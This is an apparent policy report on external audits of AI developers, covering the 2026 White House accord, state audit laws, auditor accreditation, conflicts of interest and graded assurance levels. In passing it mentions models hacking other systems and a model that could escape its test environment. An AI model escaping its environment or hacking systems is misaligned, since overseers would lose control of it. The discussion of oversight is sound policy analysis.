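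The federal government relies on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories agreed to four layers:

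- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and prevent it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks the controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

Under the US AI accord, an outside assessor judges whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company decides what its own controls are intended to do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and that the companies will meet to develop standards.

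The White House agreed dates with the companies on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold the board committee's first review by then. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist.

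No one can enforce the accord directly, but it may still have legal effects. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests that voluntary commitments can, over time, shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court might then ask why a developer had no outside auditor when its competitors did. According to the accord, turning its steps into law may make sense later.

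The White House has a separate voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. It announced in August that the framework was final, but Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document or the testing metrics.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Certification, audit or registration? |
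|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | In force; these duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Outside certification for some biometric systems; self-assessment for most others; registration of most listed systems in a database |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; takes effect January 2027 | Annual audit of large frontier developers from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Signed | State designation of verification organisations; apparently no duty on developers to use them |
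| California AB 1405 | Signed | Registration of auditors |
| White House accord | Voluntary | External assessment, promised by the signatories |

### Who checks the auditors

A recognised body usually assesses the competence and impartiality of companies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, a process called accreditation. The British and Dutch accreditation bodies have both accredited the British Standards Institution to certify companies against the standard, and their American counterpart, ANAB, has accredited Schellman. An unaccredited certifier can still issue a certificate that mentions ISO/IEC 42001, so a buyer should also look for the accreditation body's name.

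AIUC launched the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and accredits the auditors, roles that the Common Criteria keeps separate. A vendor whose agent fails therefore has less chance of an independent second opinion, and outsiders have less protection if AIUC's tests are too easy. AIUC's insurance business may partly make up for this. An insurer that pays when a certified agent causes a loss has a reason to test the agent properly, as steam boiler insurers did, but certification fees also give it a reason to pass more agents. Claims data could eventually show whether certified agents cause fewer losses than similar uncertified ones.

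Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, criticises the White House accord for not defining who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, agree with it on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report.

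Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of business relationships and independent review of the assessors' work. Her firm sells accredited assessments and would probably benefit from such rules, as the article discloses. A small research group that is good at finding dangerous behaviour in models might struggle to meet rules modelled on accounting. But her description of the gap matches the accord's wording, and she accepts that technical evaluators have expertise that assurance firms lack.

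The developer would still choose and pay the assessor, who would have the same incentives that economists have found in Common Criteria laboratories. AI assessors may be even more dependent on their clients. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, observes that many are small organisations that can easily come to depend on the companies they evaluate. Illinois's ban on payment by result does not remove the problem, because an auditor who writes a harsh report may not be hired again.

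The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry and assign an auditor to each audit. Because developers would no longer choose their auditors, an auditor could report bad news without losing the next contract.

The main weakness is that the fee system would be opt-in. Developers confident of a good result would have the most reason to join, and those with something to hide could stay out unless customers or regulators insisted on an audit from the clearinghouse. The government would also oversee the clearinghouse directly, and Garcia and Siegel Singh themselves warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence. They want Congress to ensure that the agencies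 can still supervise private auditors.

Independence also depends on who controls publication. The Financial Express opinion article *Question mark over AI giants' audits* argues that evaluators should control their technical conclusions, while developers may correct errors and identify details that would help an attacker. An independent reviewer would decide what to withhold, and the public version would record the reasons for each redaction and any serious disagreement. The Common Criteria already separates public from confidential reports. This arrangement matters more for frontier models, because the finding a developer most wants to suppress may also help an attacker.

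### Graded levels for frontier audits

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed four "AI assurance levels" for audits of frontier developers. They range from the lowest, an audit of particular systems over a limited period, to the highest, continuous verification designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

Audit levels would address part of Desai's complaint, because a two-week review of documents could no longer carry the same label as a year of access to internal models and staff. A regulator could also ask for more scrutiny of developers whose models can do more harm. For example, a company might keep a dangerous model for internal use only. A low-level auditor testing only the company's public products would miss it, but an auditor with access to training records and computing logs could notice that the computation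 did not match the released models.

Buyers could mistake these audit levels for grades of the product itself, as they can with Common Criteria assurance levels. A frontier developer could advertise a high level of audit even if the audit had found serious problems, so the level would have to appear with the findings.

The highest level would also be hard to reach with current technology, because attacks such as TEE.fail let a developer forge its servers' signed reports. For now, the auditor would need people on site and independent records of computation.

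### Cost, immature standards and false comfort

Cost is the most common practical objection. Desai warns that very expensive assessments would exclude smaller firms, though her own firm's fees are part of that cost. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned of a related danger, "regulatory moats", in a September paper, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Large developers can afford audits that keep new competitors out. Illinois avoids much of this by exempting companies with revenue of $500 million or less, but that also exempts small companies with very capable models.

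Another objection is that auditors do not yet have good enough standards. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects AI auditors to work like financial accounting firms. Financial auditors, however, compare a company's books with detailed accounting rules, and no comparable rules specify when a frontier model is safe enough. Krywko (2026) adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Supporters can answer that security evaluation also began with crude criteria, and that auditors need real cases to develop better ones. This is a good reason to start audits now, but it does little to justify letting customers rely on the early results.

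An audit can also lead people to trust a system more than they should. The British Standards Institution promoted its new schemes with a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. The survey did not show that this extra trust would be justified. A customer who sees a mark on the insurer's website may not know whether an assessor attacked the claims application, measured its accuracy or read the company's policies.

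Miranda Bogen, who heads the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology and once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, argues that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. In her view, third-party checks in finance and aviation have had similar limits. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill that OpenAI supports, would place outside evaluators in frontier laboratories. If an evaluator found that a model could escape its test environment, the effect would depend on who could delay the release. The White House accord leaves that decision to the company and its board.

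The September paper also notes that industry proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks and may miss harm to civil rights. A recruitment model that unfairly rejects older applicants could cause such harm without coming near the Illinois threshold. The EU AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, but the provider can carry out the conformity assessment itself.
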